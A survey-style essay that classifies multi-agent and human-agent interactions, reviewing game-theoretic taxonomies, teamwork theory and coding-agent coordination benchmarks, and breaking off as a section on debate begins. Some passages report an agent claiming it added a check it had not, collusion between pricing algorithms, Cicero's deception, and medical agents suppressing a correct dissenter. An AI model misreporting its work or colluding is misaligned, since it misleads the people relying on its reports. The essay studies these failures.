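The company's agent and the supplier's agent each get one point more by hiding, whatever the other does. Both therefore hide and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both revealed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. Sending messages is not enough to solve it, because each agent would gain by promising to reveal and then hiding. The agents need a way to make promises binding.

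*CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents' payoffs, u1 and u2, to define three modes of interaction between language models. In the cooperative mode u1 = u2, in the competitive mode u1 ≠ u2 and the agents have adversarial objectives, and in the neutral mode their goals are unrelated. The condition u1 ≠ u2 is not enough on its own to identify competition, since it holds in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in a pure contest. Cooperation also doesn't require identical payoffs. If one agent counted every success double, its payoff would be twice the other's, but the two would still agree on every choice.

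*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems by comparing the direction in which payoffs move. Players have purely common interests if whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others', and two players have purely conflicting interests if whatever raises one's payoff lowers the other's. All cases in between are mixed.

Pure conflict is a small part of the range of possible games. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With three or more players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces against a third. These counts don't show how often each kind of game occurs in practice, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too. Machine learning researchers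 have still paid it a lot of attention, through chess, Go and two-player poker. In a rough count based on keywords, studies of pure conflict received 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers. This history may help explain why taxonomies of AI agents readily include opponents but often omit parties with mixed motives.

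Payoffs are harder to assign to AI agents than to people, because an agent's payoff can mean the objective in its instructions or the benefit to whoever it works for. These can differ. Debating agents, for example, have opposite assignments but serve a shared purpose. Agents can also conflict even when they serve their own sides faithfully. If a company's agent and a supplier's agent each do exactly what their own side wants, they will still clash over the price.

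### Better off alone

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, developed a different test in the 1990s. They ask whether each agent is better off for the other's presence, which gives four types of interaction:

- symmetric cooperative: both agents prefer some deal to achieving their goals alone;
- symmetric compromise: both would rather be alone in the world, but since they are not, a deal is better for both than leaving things as they are;
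- non-symmetric cooperative/compromise: one agent welcomes the other's presence, while the other would rather be alone;
- conflict: no deal is acceptable to both.

They illustrate the types with blocks that two agents move between numbered slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, and so does putting it down. An agent can hold only one block at a time. A white block is in slot 1 and a black block is in slot 2.

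In the cooperative case, slot 3 is empty. The first agent wants the white block by itself in slot 2, and the second wants the black block by itself in slot 1. Working alone, the first agent would have to move the black block to slot 3 and then the white block to slot 2, which takes four steps, counting each lift and each put-down as one. The second agent would also need four steps. If they work together, each can lift one block at the same time and put it down in the other's place, which takes each agent only two steps.

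For the compromise case, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add two grey blocks in slot 3. The first agent now wants the white block in slot 2 and the second wants the black block in slot 1, in both cases not directly on the table. Either agent could achieve its goal alone in two operations, picking up its block and putting it down on top of the other's. To satisfy both, they need a grey block as a base in each slot, so all four blocks have to move, which takes eight operations. One agent picks up the white or black block, holds it and later puts it down, while the other carries out the remaining six operations.

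Whether they agree to this depends on the worth of each goal, meaning the most that the agent would pay to achieve it. There is an acceptable deal if the two worths add up to at least 8 and neither is below 2. Suppose that the first agent's goal is worth 3 and the second's is worth 6. Their combined worth is 9, so there is a surplus of 1 to share. They can split it evenly by drawing lots for the two roles, with the first agent getting the cheap role seven times out of eight:

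- first agent: 3 − (7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6) = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5;
- second agent: 6 − (1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6) = 6 − 5.5 = 0.5.

The second agent can expect to do more than twice as much work, just because it wants its goal more. Each agent therefore has an incentive to pretend it doesn't care about its goal, even though both want a deal.

In the conflict case, the first agent wants the white block on top of the black one in slot 2, and the second wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1, so no arrangement satisfies both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that the agents toss a coin to decide which one gets its way.

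Even agents in conflict may have something to do together first. In another example, the agents want the same block in different slots, but both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks elsewhere. Each values its whole goal at 12 and would pay 10 to achieve it alone. If they toss a coin straight away, each can expect to gain ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, the winner has to pay only 2 more. The expected gain rises to ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (The paper gives 4 in its text, which leaves out what the loser spent on the stack, although its own formula includes it.)

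These types do not depend on rank. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that all agents have the same abilities, and they prefer negotiation rules that give no agent a special role. The agents in conflict over the blocks are therefore as equal in rank as the agents that cooperate, and the two cases differ only in the agents' goals.

The test can be hard for an observer to apply, however. A driver at a junction can tell from another car's lane where its driver wants to go, but not how much that driver cares about getting there soon. The same encounter could be a compromise or a conflict depending on how much each party values its goal, which only that party knows and has reason to misstate.

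### Rank inside a shared goal

Later schemes treat rank as a separate matter or as a subdivision of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues list four dimensions of situations where the parties could achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses, which they call cooperative opportunities. The first two are the degree of common interest and the kinds of parties, such as humans, machines or organisations. The third is whether the aim is to help an individual or, as a social planner would, a whole population. The fourth is the scope of the research field. Only the first two describe the interaction itself, and the second resembles the distinction between the two columns of the four-mode scheme.

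In one account of the field, coordination is vertical when one party is clearly the principal, whose wishes take priority, and horizontal when several parties' preferences count. A person and an AI agent usually have a vertical relation. If the agent is aligned, meaning that it wants what the person intends, the two have pure common interest. A lawyer and an aligned agent would therefore share a goal completely, even though the lawyer's wishes take priority.

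*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides interactions mainly by goals, into collaboration, competition and coopetition, in which the parties work together on some matters and compete on others. Collaboration has four subtypes. In delegation, one party, usually the human, gives explicit instructions at the start. In supervision, that party also monitors the work and intervenes. In cooperation, the parties pool their efforts voluntarily, and in coordination they align their actions to avoid getting in each other's way. The hierarchical and symbiotic modes of the four-mode scheme would both count as collaboration here, and the difference in rank between them would appear only in the subtypes.

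The scheme does not divide competition into such subtypes, though a person may compete with an agent on equal terms or have little power against it. It does have a separate category for mixed motives, coopetition, which the survey illustrates with people and agents playing a prisoner's dilemma together.

Taxonomies differ in how they classify negotiation, which involves mixed motives. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes it as a hybrid of cooperation and competition, because agents with conflicting interests look for a result that both can accept. Liu and colleagues place it in the adversarial cell.

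### Interests of people outside the pair

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which systems of several agents fail, based on the agents' own goals and whether anyone else wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same objective, as when the two driving models pulled over to different sides. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when objectives are mixed. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so two negotiators who both hide their urgency are in conflict even if they remain polite. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want. It generally happens in secret and harms someone else.

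Petrol pricing in Germany is cited as a real-world case of collusion. Filling stations there began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The study behind these figures infers collusion from the prices, which are strong evidence but not a record of an agreement. The competing stations had partly shared and partly opposed goals. A payoff table for two such stations would show higher prices as a success and leave out the drivers who paid them.

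The same pair of agents can count as a success or a failure depending on who deployed them and why. If a company has one agent summarize a contract and another check the summary for mistakes, cooperation between them is a failure when it leads the second agent to stop checking.

*Relational Archetypes* takes outsiders into account by letting one interaction have several labels. To the passive, deterministic, assistive and cooperative modes it adds competition, in which the parties' goals interfere with each other, and confrontation, in which conflicting goals lead to a dispute. It gives an example of each:

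| Archetype | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Passive | Monitors emails in the background and filters notifications |
| Deterministic | Runs a fixed workflow, such as regular email backups |
| Assistive | Summarises meetings or organises files |
| Cooperative | Analyses large amounts of data while a human expert guides it |
| Competitive | Writes code for senior engineers whom junior developers would otherwise assist |
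| Confrontational | Deletes online comments against the will of the people who wrote them |

A self-driving taxi assists its passenger while competing with a human taxi driver for the fare. The paper says that all six archetypes can occur at once, but it doesn't specify which people to count or how much weight to give each person's goals.

Without a rule for effects on outsiders, the competitive label could apply to almost anything, because nearly every useful agent does work that a person might otherwise have been paid for. The junior developers' interests conflict with the use of the coding agent, but they may never deal with it directly, as two negotiators do with each other. It is safer for a classification of interactions to label each pair that deals with each other and record effects on others separately, as Hammond and colleagues do with collusion.

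### Goals as a third axis

The following table adds goals to the two axes of *Nature's Insight*. It does not appear in any of the published schemes discussed here. "Equal" means neither party has authority over the other, and "opposed" means the outcome one party wants rules out the one the other wants. The name in italics is the mode that covers the cell in the four-mode scheme.

| | Agent and agent | Human and agent |
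|---|---|---|
| **Equal, shared goal** | *Cooperative interaction*: two agents split a contract's clauses between them | *Symbiotic partnership*: a lawyer and an agent must both approve a reading before it goes to the client |
| **Equal, opposed goals** | *No mode*: the agents of two rival customers bid for a supplier's last delivery slot | *No mode*: a person plays chess against an agent |
| **Unequal, shared goal** | *No mode*: a manager agent assigns clauses to worker agents | *Hierarchical partnership*: a lawyer orders a list of termination clauses |
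| **Unequal, opposed goals** | *Adversarial interaction*: a security agent can cut off an agent that is trying to copy customer data | *No mode*: a moderating agent deletes a comment that its writer wants to keep |

Besides the two gaps in the agent column, the four-mode scheme has no place for people and agents with opposed goals, whether or not they are equals. Such encounters are common because people often deal with agents that work for somebody else. When a passenger claims a refund from an airline's agent, the two are not partners, and the agent may have the power to refuse.

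Both modes in the human column involve a shared goal and differ only in rank, whereas the modes in the agent column differ in both rank and goals. An experimenter who found a difference in accuracy between cooperative and adversarial interaction therefore could not tell whether it came from the agents' rank or their goals.

The two modes for agents seem to differ mainly in the agents' goals. Liu and colleagues sum up the interplay between agents with the phrase "whether aligned or opposed". The scheme makes most sense as two lists, one sorting pairs of agents by their goals and the other sorting human-agent pairs by their rank.

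The eight cells leave out mixed motives, which cover most of the possible games. Adding "mixed" as a third value for goals would produce twelve cells. Another option is to classify each issue separately. The company's agent and the supplier's agent share the goal of signing a contract but have opposed goals about the price, so they would belong in two rows.

### Cicero and its six rivals

Cicero, an AI agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a clear example of an agent with mixed goals. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the game as both cooperative and competitive. Seven players each lead a European power on the eve of the First World War and try to capture territories called supply centres. They negotiate before submitting their moves. Cicero combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning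 system that inferred what the other players believed and intended.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains why Diplomacy forces players to be both partners and rivals. The seven powers start roughly balanced, so a player needs allies to get ahead. But players win as individuals, so alliances eventually break down. In one of the paper's examples, England offers to support Germany's fleet if it moves to Sweden. Germany agrees, then moves to Sweden in one version and attacks England in Norway in the other. The messages before the move could be the same in both versions, so only the orders show whether the two were cooperating.

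In the table of eight cells, Cicero clearly belongs in the human column when it plays against people, and in an equal row because no player can give another a binding order. But its goals don't fit a single category. Its overall goal is to win, which rules out victory for the other six players, yet for a few turns it may also share a goal with one of them, such as defeating a common neighbour. It has six such relations at once, and any of them can change in the next turn.

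Even a player who plans a betrayal shares some interests with the victim. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which reports observations by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, notes that lies in Diplomacy only work if they are rare, because each one makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again. Zlotkin and Rosenschein excluded this kind of reasoning from their model by assuming that agents keep their public commitments and that past encounters do not affect later ones. Applying their four types to a game like Diplomacy would require a separate label for each turn, and the right label would depend on what each player expected to happen later.

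Liu and colleagues classify Cicero under symbiotic partnership, yet they describe its setting as "a deeply social and adversarial environment". Tests of its play also give little evidence that it won through partnership. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly all the games, even against top players. However, it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI, and its messages were more about transactions than building alliances.

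They also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three of the seven players able to send messages in each game. The best form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres. Together with the human games, this suggests that tactics account for most of Cicero's victories, though talk could still help against people, who can be persuaded or offended in ways that a copy of Cicero perhaps cannot.

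### Styles of reasoning

A defender of the four-mode scheme could reply that it is meant to classify reasoning, not interests. Its four modes are subtypes of interactive reasoning, and according to its caption, the diagram highlights "how reasoning manifests differently" across types of interaction. On this reading, "adversarial" describes an agent that anticipates objections and looks for weaknesses, whatever it or its owner ultimately wants. This would explain why agents that debate on behalf of the same company count as adversarial, and why Cicero, which has to work out what people want and adapt to them in conversation, counts as symbiotic.

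An instruction can change an agent's style without giving it anything to win or lose. Pandey and colleagues had pairs of small open models hold 5,760 conversations and told them only in the opening prompt whether to work together on a puzzle, outwit an opponent in a negotiation or chat casually. No real payoffs depended on the result, but the models still wrote differently. For instance, the competitive conversations were more toxic, and the cooperative ones repeated common words more.

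The same results offer less support for dividing conversations into cooperative and adversarial styles. On the paper's main measure of how varied a conversation is, cooperative conversations averaged 0.163, competitive ones 0.155 and casual ones 0.247. Most of the difference in scores was between conversations with a purpose and those without one. Since each prompt also set a different task, even the smaller differences may reflect the topics, such as puzzles and negotiations, rather than cooperation and competition.

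Classifying the modes by reasoning style helps with debate, which fits worst in a classification by interests, but it helps less with the rest of the scheme. The vertical axis is still labelled equality, which describes rank rather than style of argument. A manager agent that decides how to divide a task and whether to reject the result also reasons in a way that the other modes for agents do not describe. Most importantly, a scheme of reasoning styles would need an adversarial mode in the human column, because an agent negotiating a price has to consider that the other side may be bluffing, whether it is a program or a person.

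## Cooperation between agents of equal standing

Two agents with a shared goal have no reason to bluff, but each must still learn a lot about the other. If they split a forty-page contract and neither can give orders, each needs some idea of what the other has read, what it will do next and which clauses it regards as its own. Each also has to judge when a discovery is worth a message, and notice when the plan no longer works, for instance because an annex is missing. Without a manager, who could settle most of these matters with an order, the agents have to rely on inference, agreement or convention.

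### Half the facts each

Suppose a contract is dangerous only if the company will store customer data and the cap on what the company owes does not cover data leaks. Agent A can learn the first fact from the first half of the contract, and agent B can learn the second fact from the second half. Each fact holds in half of all contracts, independently of the other, so there are four equally likely cases. Each agent files a verdict, and the review succeeds only if both verdicts are correct.

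Without messages, each agent can follow one of four policies: always approve, always reject, reject if its own fact is true, or reject if its own fact is false. That makes 16 pairs of policies. The best pair is for both agents to always approve, which succeeds in three of the four cases but fails in the only dangerous one. If each agent rejects whenever its own fact looks worrying, they both reject the dangerous contract but disagree about two harmless ones, so they succeed in only two cases.

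| | Correct verdict | No messages | A writes to B | Each writes to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither fact true** | Approve | Success | Success | Success |
| **Only A's fact true** | Approve | Success | Success | Success |
| **Only B's fact true** | Approve | Success | Success | Success |
| **Both facts true** | Reject | Failure: both approve | Failure: B rejects, A approves | Success |

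A single message from A does not raise the score, because A still doesn't know what B has read. That message would be enough if the two had agreed beforehand that only B files a verdict, so dividing roles can save a message.

A could send even fewer messages by writing only when its fact is true, so that silence means "no". But B would then have to know that A has finished reading. Silence could also mean that A is still reading, that it has crashed, or that B hasn't opened its message. If B opens the message only after giving its verdict, the pair does no better than if A had never written.

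### Joint commitments and shared plans

Computer scientists studied cooperation between agents long before language models. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrasted ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not a team because they have not decided to do something together, as drivers in a convoy have.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of a convoy to show that acting together takes more than each party intending to do its own part. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing obliges it to stop and explain. Even two considerate drivers can lose each other if B pulls over with engine trouble and A drives on, concluding that B now knows the way.

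Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Agents x and y have one for a goal p, held for a reason q, if three conditions are met:

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both want p to become true;
- until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each either still wants p or has privately found that p is achieved or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed.

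Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Under the last condition, an agent that finds the annex missing may stop trying to review it but must tell the other agent. A can therefore assume that B is still following until B signals otherwise. Levesque and colleagues assumed for simplicity that agents can always reach the right mutual belief in the end, but lost messages can prevent this.

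*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which translates joint intentions into a mathematical model of teamwork, notes that the theory includes no claim that a team following it performs as well as possible. A team that reports every discovery may use more resources on messages than the messages are worth.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, concentrated on the content of the plan. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne and they make dessert together. Neither needs the details of the other's recipe, but they can't both use the same pan at once, and both must know how they will make the dessert. Collaborators in this theory have:

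- a mutual belief about the recipe for the whole task, which may still be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the whole task gets done, and that the others succeed in their parts;
- individual or shared plans for each part.

The intention that others succeed distinguishes this from a mere division of labour. If Kate intended only to make her appetiser, she could take the pan that Dan needs without giving up anything she intended. Grosz and Kraus also allowed for agents to fill in their plans as they work. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without yet choosing a recipe, and either cook may contract out part of the work to somebody else.

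Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether acting together requires a special kind of intention. According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Bratman holds that ordinary intentions are enough if they interlock with each other and with mutual beliefs. If Bratman is right, an agent that can already plan alone may need better beliefs about its partner rather than a new kind of goal.

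### The decision model and its complexity

The standard mathematical model of such a team has an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, define it with these parts:

- m agents, and a finite set S of states that the world can be in;
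- for each agent i, a set of actions and a set Ωᵢ of observations;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ), which give the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ;
- observation probabilities O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′), which give the chance that each agent then sees a particular thing;
- a single reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) for the whole team, and a number of steps T, called the horizon.

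In the contract example, the state is one of the four combinations of facts, each agent observes its own fact, the actions are verdicts, and the reward is 1 if both verdicts are right. The problem is called "decentralised" because each agent i follows a policy δᵢ that maps only its own history of observations to an action. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps.

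The number of policies grows very fast with the number of steps. If each agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step, a three-step policy specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and two agents have 16,384 possible pairs of policies. Over five steps, each policy specifies 31 actions, and there are 2⁶² pairs, or about 4.6 quintillion.

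Teamwork is harder than working alone because the best action for one agent depends on what the other would do in situations the first cannot see. The number of policies alone does not explain the difference, because a single agent with incomplete information also has an enormous number of them. But that agent can keep track of how likely each state is and work out the best action for each situation separately.

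Bernstein and colleagues compared how hard it is, with one agent and with several, to decide whether some set of policies earns at least a given reward over a horizon shorter than the number of states. When a single agent sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. When a single agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete and probably has no polynomial-time solution. When two or more agents each see only part of the state, it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a computer could guess a solution and check it in exponential time. P and NEXP are provably different, so no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

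The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two positions in a huge square grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a type of tile for its position without knowing the other's position. The team avoids a penalty only if equal positions get equal tiles, neighbouring tiles match and the top left corner has a prescribed tile. Because any two positions may come up, the agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed in advance on a consistent tiling of the entire grid. Picking two positions in a grid about a million squares wide takes only 80 coin tosses, but the grid has about a trillion squares, so a team problem with a short description can require solving an enormous puzzle.

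The theorem implies that no language-model agents, however capable, will find the best joint policy quickly in every case. But it concerns worst cases and exact optima, so it doesn't show that cooperation is hard in ordinary cases. Two programming agents, for example, usually need only a program that works. Human teams face the same limit and still finish projects. The theorem therefore can't explain why two agents fail at a task that one of them could do alone.

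The difficulty of the problem also depends on communication. If two agents could share every observation instantly and without using computing power, they could act like one agent with two sets of sensors, and the problem would be only as hard as a single-agent one. Language-model agents can write almost anything to each other, but writing and reading take time and computing power, and a message helps only if it arrives before the decision it concerns.

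### STEAM and the helicopter pilots

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe turned these theories into a working program called STEAM. It grew out of a military training simulator in which software pilots flew attack helicopters in companies of up to eight. Programmers had first written coordination rules by hand for each situation, such as a rule that the scout reports after inspecting the battle position.

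As missions became more complex, the pilots failed in unforeseen ways. One scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it. Each company had a commander, so the pilots were not strictly equals, but the duty to inform the team applied to the commander too.

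Each pilot ran its own copy of Soar, a general architecture for building agents. Soar arranged the pilot's behaviour as a hierarchy of plans, each with rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop. STEAM added about 300 rules that did not mention helicopters at all. They covered four jobs:

1. **Representing the team.** The agent recorded which plans belonged to the company and which were its own. Carrying out the mission was a team plan, but hiding behind a hill was not.
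2. **Making and ending commitments.** Members communicated to establish mutual belief when they took up a joint intention and when they dropped it. A commander who wanted to break off therefore had to tell the others.
3. **Monitoring and repair.** The agent kept track of whether teammates could still do their parts. If the scout was lost, the team could reorganise and give its role to somebody else.
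4. **Choosing when to speak.** The agent weighed the cost and risk of a message against the harm that might result if teammates acted without it.

Because the rules were general, Tambe could reuse them for teams of up to sixteen transport and escort helicopters, and for simulated football. Somebody still had to write the team's plans and roles in a form the program could use. A language model can instead read a description of the task and negotiate roles in ordinary English, but it has no built-in rule requiring it to report a crash, a change of plan or a finished job.

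Grosz and Kraus warned that designers have to build in the ability to collaborate from the start, because it "cannot be patched on" later. Researchers have since added it to language-model agents that were built without it, and measured the result.

### Coding agents in one codebase

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. It is based on 150 records of agents at work, and the paper then applies it to 1,642 records from seven systems. System design problems made up 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents 32.3% and poor checking of the work 23.5%, although other counts in the paper give different splits. Most of the seven systems had a hierarchy or a central agent, so these figures are weak evidence about agents of equal standing. They also come from models of the GPT-4o generation,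 which developers have since replaced several times.

The best evidence on cooperation between peers comes from programming, where tests can establish whether the joint product works. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program, and each could see only its own instructions. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

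Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Letting the agents message each other reduced clashing edits for most models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use.

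In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had its own feature to deliver, some of this decline would occur even without coordination problems, because more features could fail. But if features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

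The models in CooperBench are now obsolete, but Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in November 2026 in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks that imitate a company in which programmers give their agents separate requests without consulting each other. In complementary tasks, the two agents' code has to work together, which it may not do if, for example, one agent's function returns a list where the other expects a dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both agents need to change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one might make a sorting command ignore capitalization while the other makes it sort in reverse, so that neither version does both, although a single command could.

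The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
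| Two at once, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Agents that are unaware of each other are not working as a team, so their low scores are not surprising. More surprisingly, neither awareness of each other nor a shared message file made a significant difference for Opus 4.8. A different message system, with a separate inbox for each agent, raised success on contradictory tasks to 32%, still about half the single agent's rate. Three smaller open models showed the same pattern when paired, with average success on contradictory tasks falling from 60% to 19%. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.8, so these results also describe an earlier, though recent, generation.

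Giving each agent its partner's request recovered most of the loss. This suggests that the agents mainly lacked full knowledge of what their partner was trying to do. Either agent could have shared this by forwarding its instructions in its first message. But the agents in this condition were also told to solve both problems together, and in 15% of conversations one did all the work while the other withdrew. On contradictory tasks, the pair used 2.74 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the single agent, after adjusting for differences in token prices.

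### Understanding a partner and keeping a promise

An agent can fail its partner by misunderstanding what the partner is doing or by breaking a promise. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other acted as if that work did not exist, which they call a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. In the other 26%, the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for instance because one never answered a direct question.

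In an example of the first kind, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put its code. The merge still failed because the first agent then wrote its part as if the partner's code would not be there. In an example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The partner could not have found out because it could not see the other agent's copy.

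*AECP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for coding agents, treats both kinds as one gap between what agents tell each other and what they then do. But they need different remedies. In a failure of expectation, the recipient has the information and doesn't use it. A broken promise is the sender's failure, and comparing the sender's code with a record of what it promised can expose it. The protocol tries to help recipients use what they have learned and to check code against recorded commitments.

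Opus 4.8 failed differently. Its agents discussed the right piece of code in 88% of contradictory tasks and 76% of complementary tasks, and reached a concrete agreement in 59% and 74% respectively. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often tried to keep their agreements but failed. Some changed variable names or the order of imports, which made the two versions clash. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other or avoided the disputed code.

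Timing was also a problem. Agents sent most messages early, but recipients never read about a third of them and read only 21–23% before making their own first edit. The way messages were delivered partly explains this. In CooperBench, the software inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt, whereas agents in ParallACT had to check for messages themselves. Automatic insertion would prevent unread messages, but Khatua and colleagues found many failures in which the recipient already had the message in its prompt.

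The two studies used different tasks, channels and ways of classifying failures, so they don't establish that newer models keep their promises better. Counting causes in failed runs also doesn't measure how often the same behaviour occurs in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its taxonomy, which covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

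More information about a partner can make cooperation worse. When agents in ParallACT worked one after the other, the second overwrote the first's work in 15% of hand-offs if it saw only the current files, and in 30% if it also saw the history of edits. The transcripts suggest that the second agent compared the earlier edits with its own request and mistook them for failed attempts to fulfil it. Without the history, it sometimes accepted the first agent's code as part of the program and built on it.

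Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the failures of expectation. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But a partner working on a separate copy can offer little except such claims. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this hypothesis.

Specific early agreements seem to help. In CooperBench, 29.4% of pairs had clashing edits when the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% when it did not. In the ParallACT condition where agents knew each other's requests, pairs that named an owner for the disputed code passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that didn't. These are correlations, and easier tasks may make it easier to agree on an owner. However, the benefit of early planning in CooperBench held at almost every level of difficulty.

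*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding most of this negotiation by scheduling the work before any agent starts. A planner gives agents working at the same time parts of the program that do not overlap, and merges a changed interface before the code that depends on it. The planner must know every task in advance, which makes the arrangement more like a managed team. Programmers who give their agents separate requests at different times have no such planner.

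### Agreement without checking

When two programming agents agree on a wrong answer, tests expose the error. In other work, agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the answer is right. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied six systems in which agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. An automated auditor followed 14,400 cases and looked for ten kinds of failure that the researchers had identified in earlier logs from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both since superseded.

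In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views during discussion instead of re-examining the patient's data. Unsupported claims about the facts or images appeared in 16.63% of cases and often survived into later rounds. In one case, an agent chose the right answer at first but mistook a label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the agents then based their discussion on the imagined surgery.

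The final answers often depended on the status or number of the agents supporting them. In 28.76% of cases, the system gave extra weight to a particular role instead of checking the evidence, so agents meant to contribute as colleagues did not have equal influence. This bias appeared in 35.30% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 68.75% of third attempts. The increase may partly be because the cases that reach a third attempt are likely to be harder.

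A wrong majority suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of all audited cases. The risk to a correct dissenter is higher, because that total includes cases where no minority was right. The percentages are approximate, since medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures the auditor had flagged, 20 of each kind, and rejected 48.

If two coding agents have incompatible plans, their program breaks and somebody notices. But if a team of medical agents suppresses a dissenter, a clinician who receives only the summary sees a confident recommendation and can't tell that any agent disagreed. Zhu and colleagues therefore want such systems to show dissenting views, and they advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous answer as a hypothesis to check.

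## Debate between agents

One obvious way to keep teams from agreeing too easily, as the medical agents did when they settled on a false consensus, is to have some agents argue the other side. Researchers call this debate, but they use the word for two procedures. In judged debate, agents defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In peer discussion, agents read each other's answers, revise their own and usually settle any remaining disagreement by a vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judged debate and explicitly distinguishes it from peer discussion. The distinction matters because evidence that one procedure works is often no evidence that the other does.

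### One name, two procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used peer discussion among copies of one model to improve their answers.

| | Judged debate | Peer discussion |
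|---|---|---|
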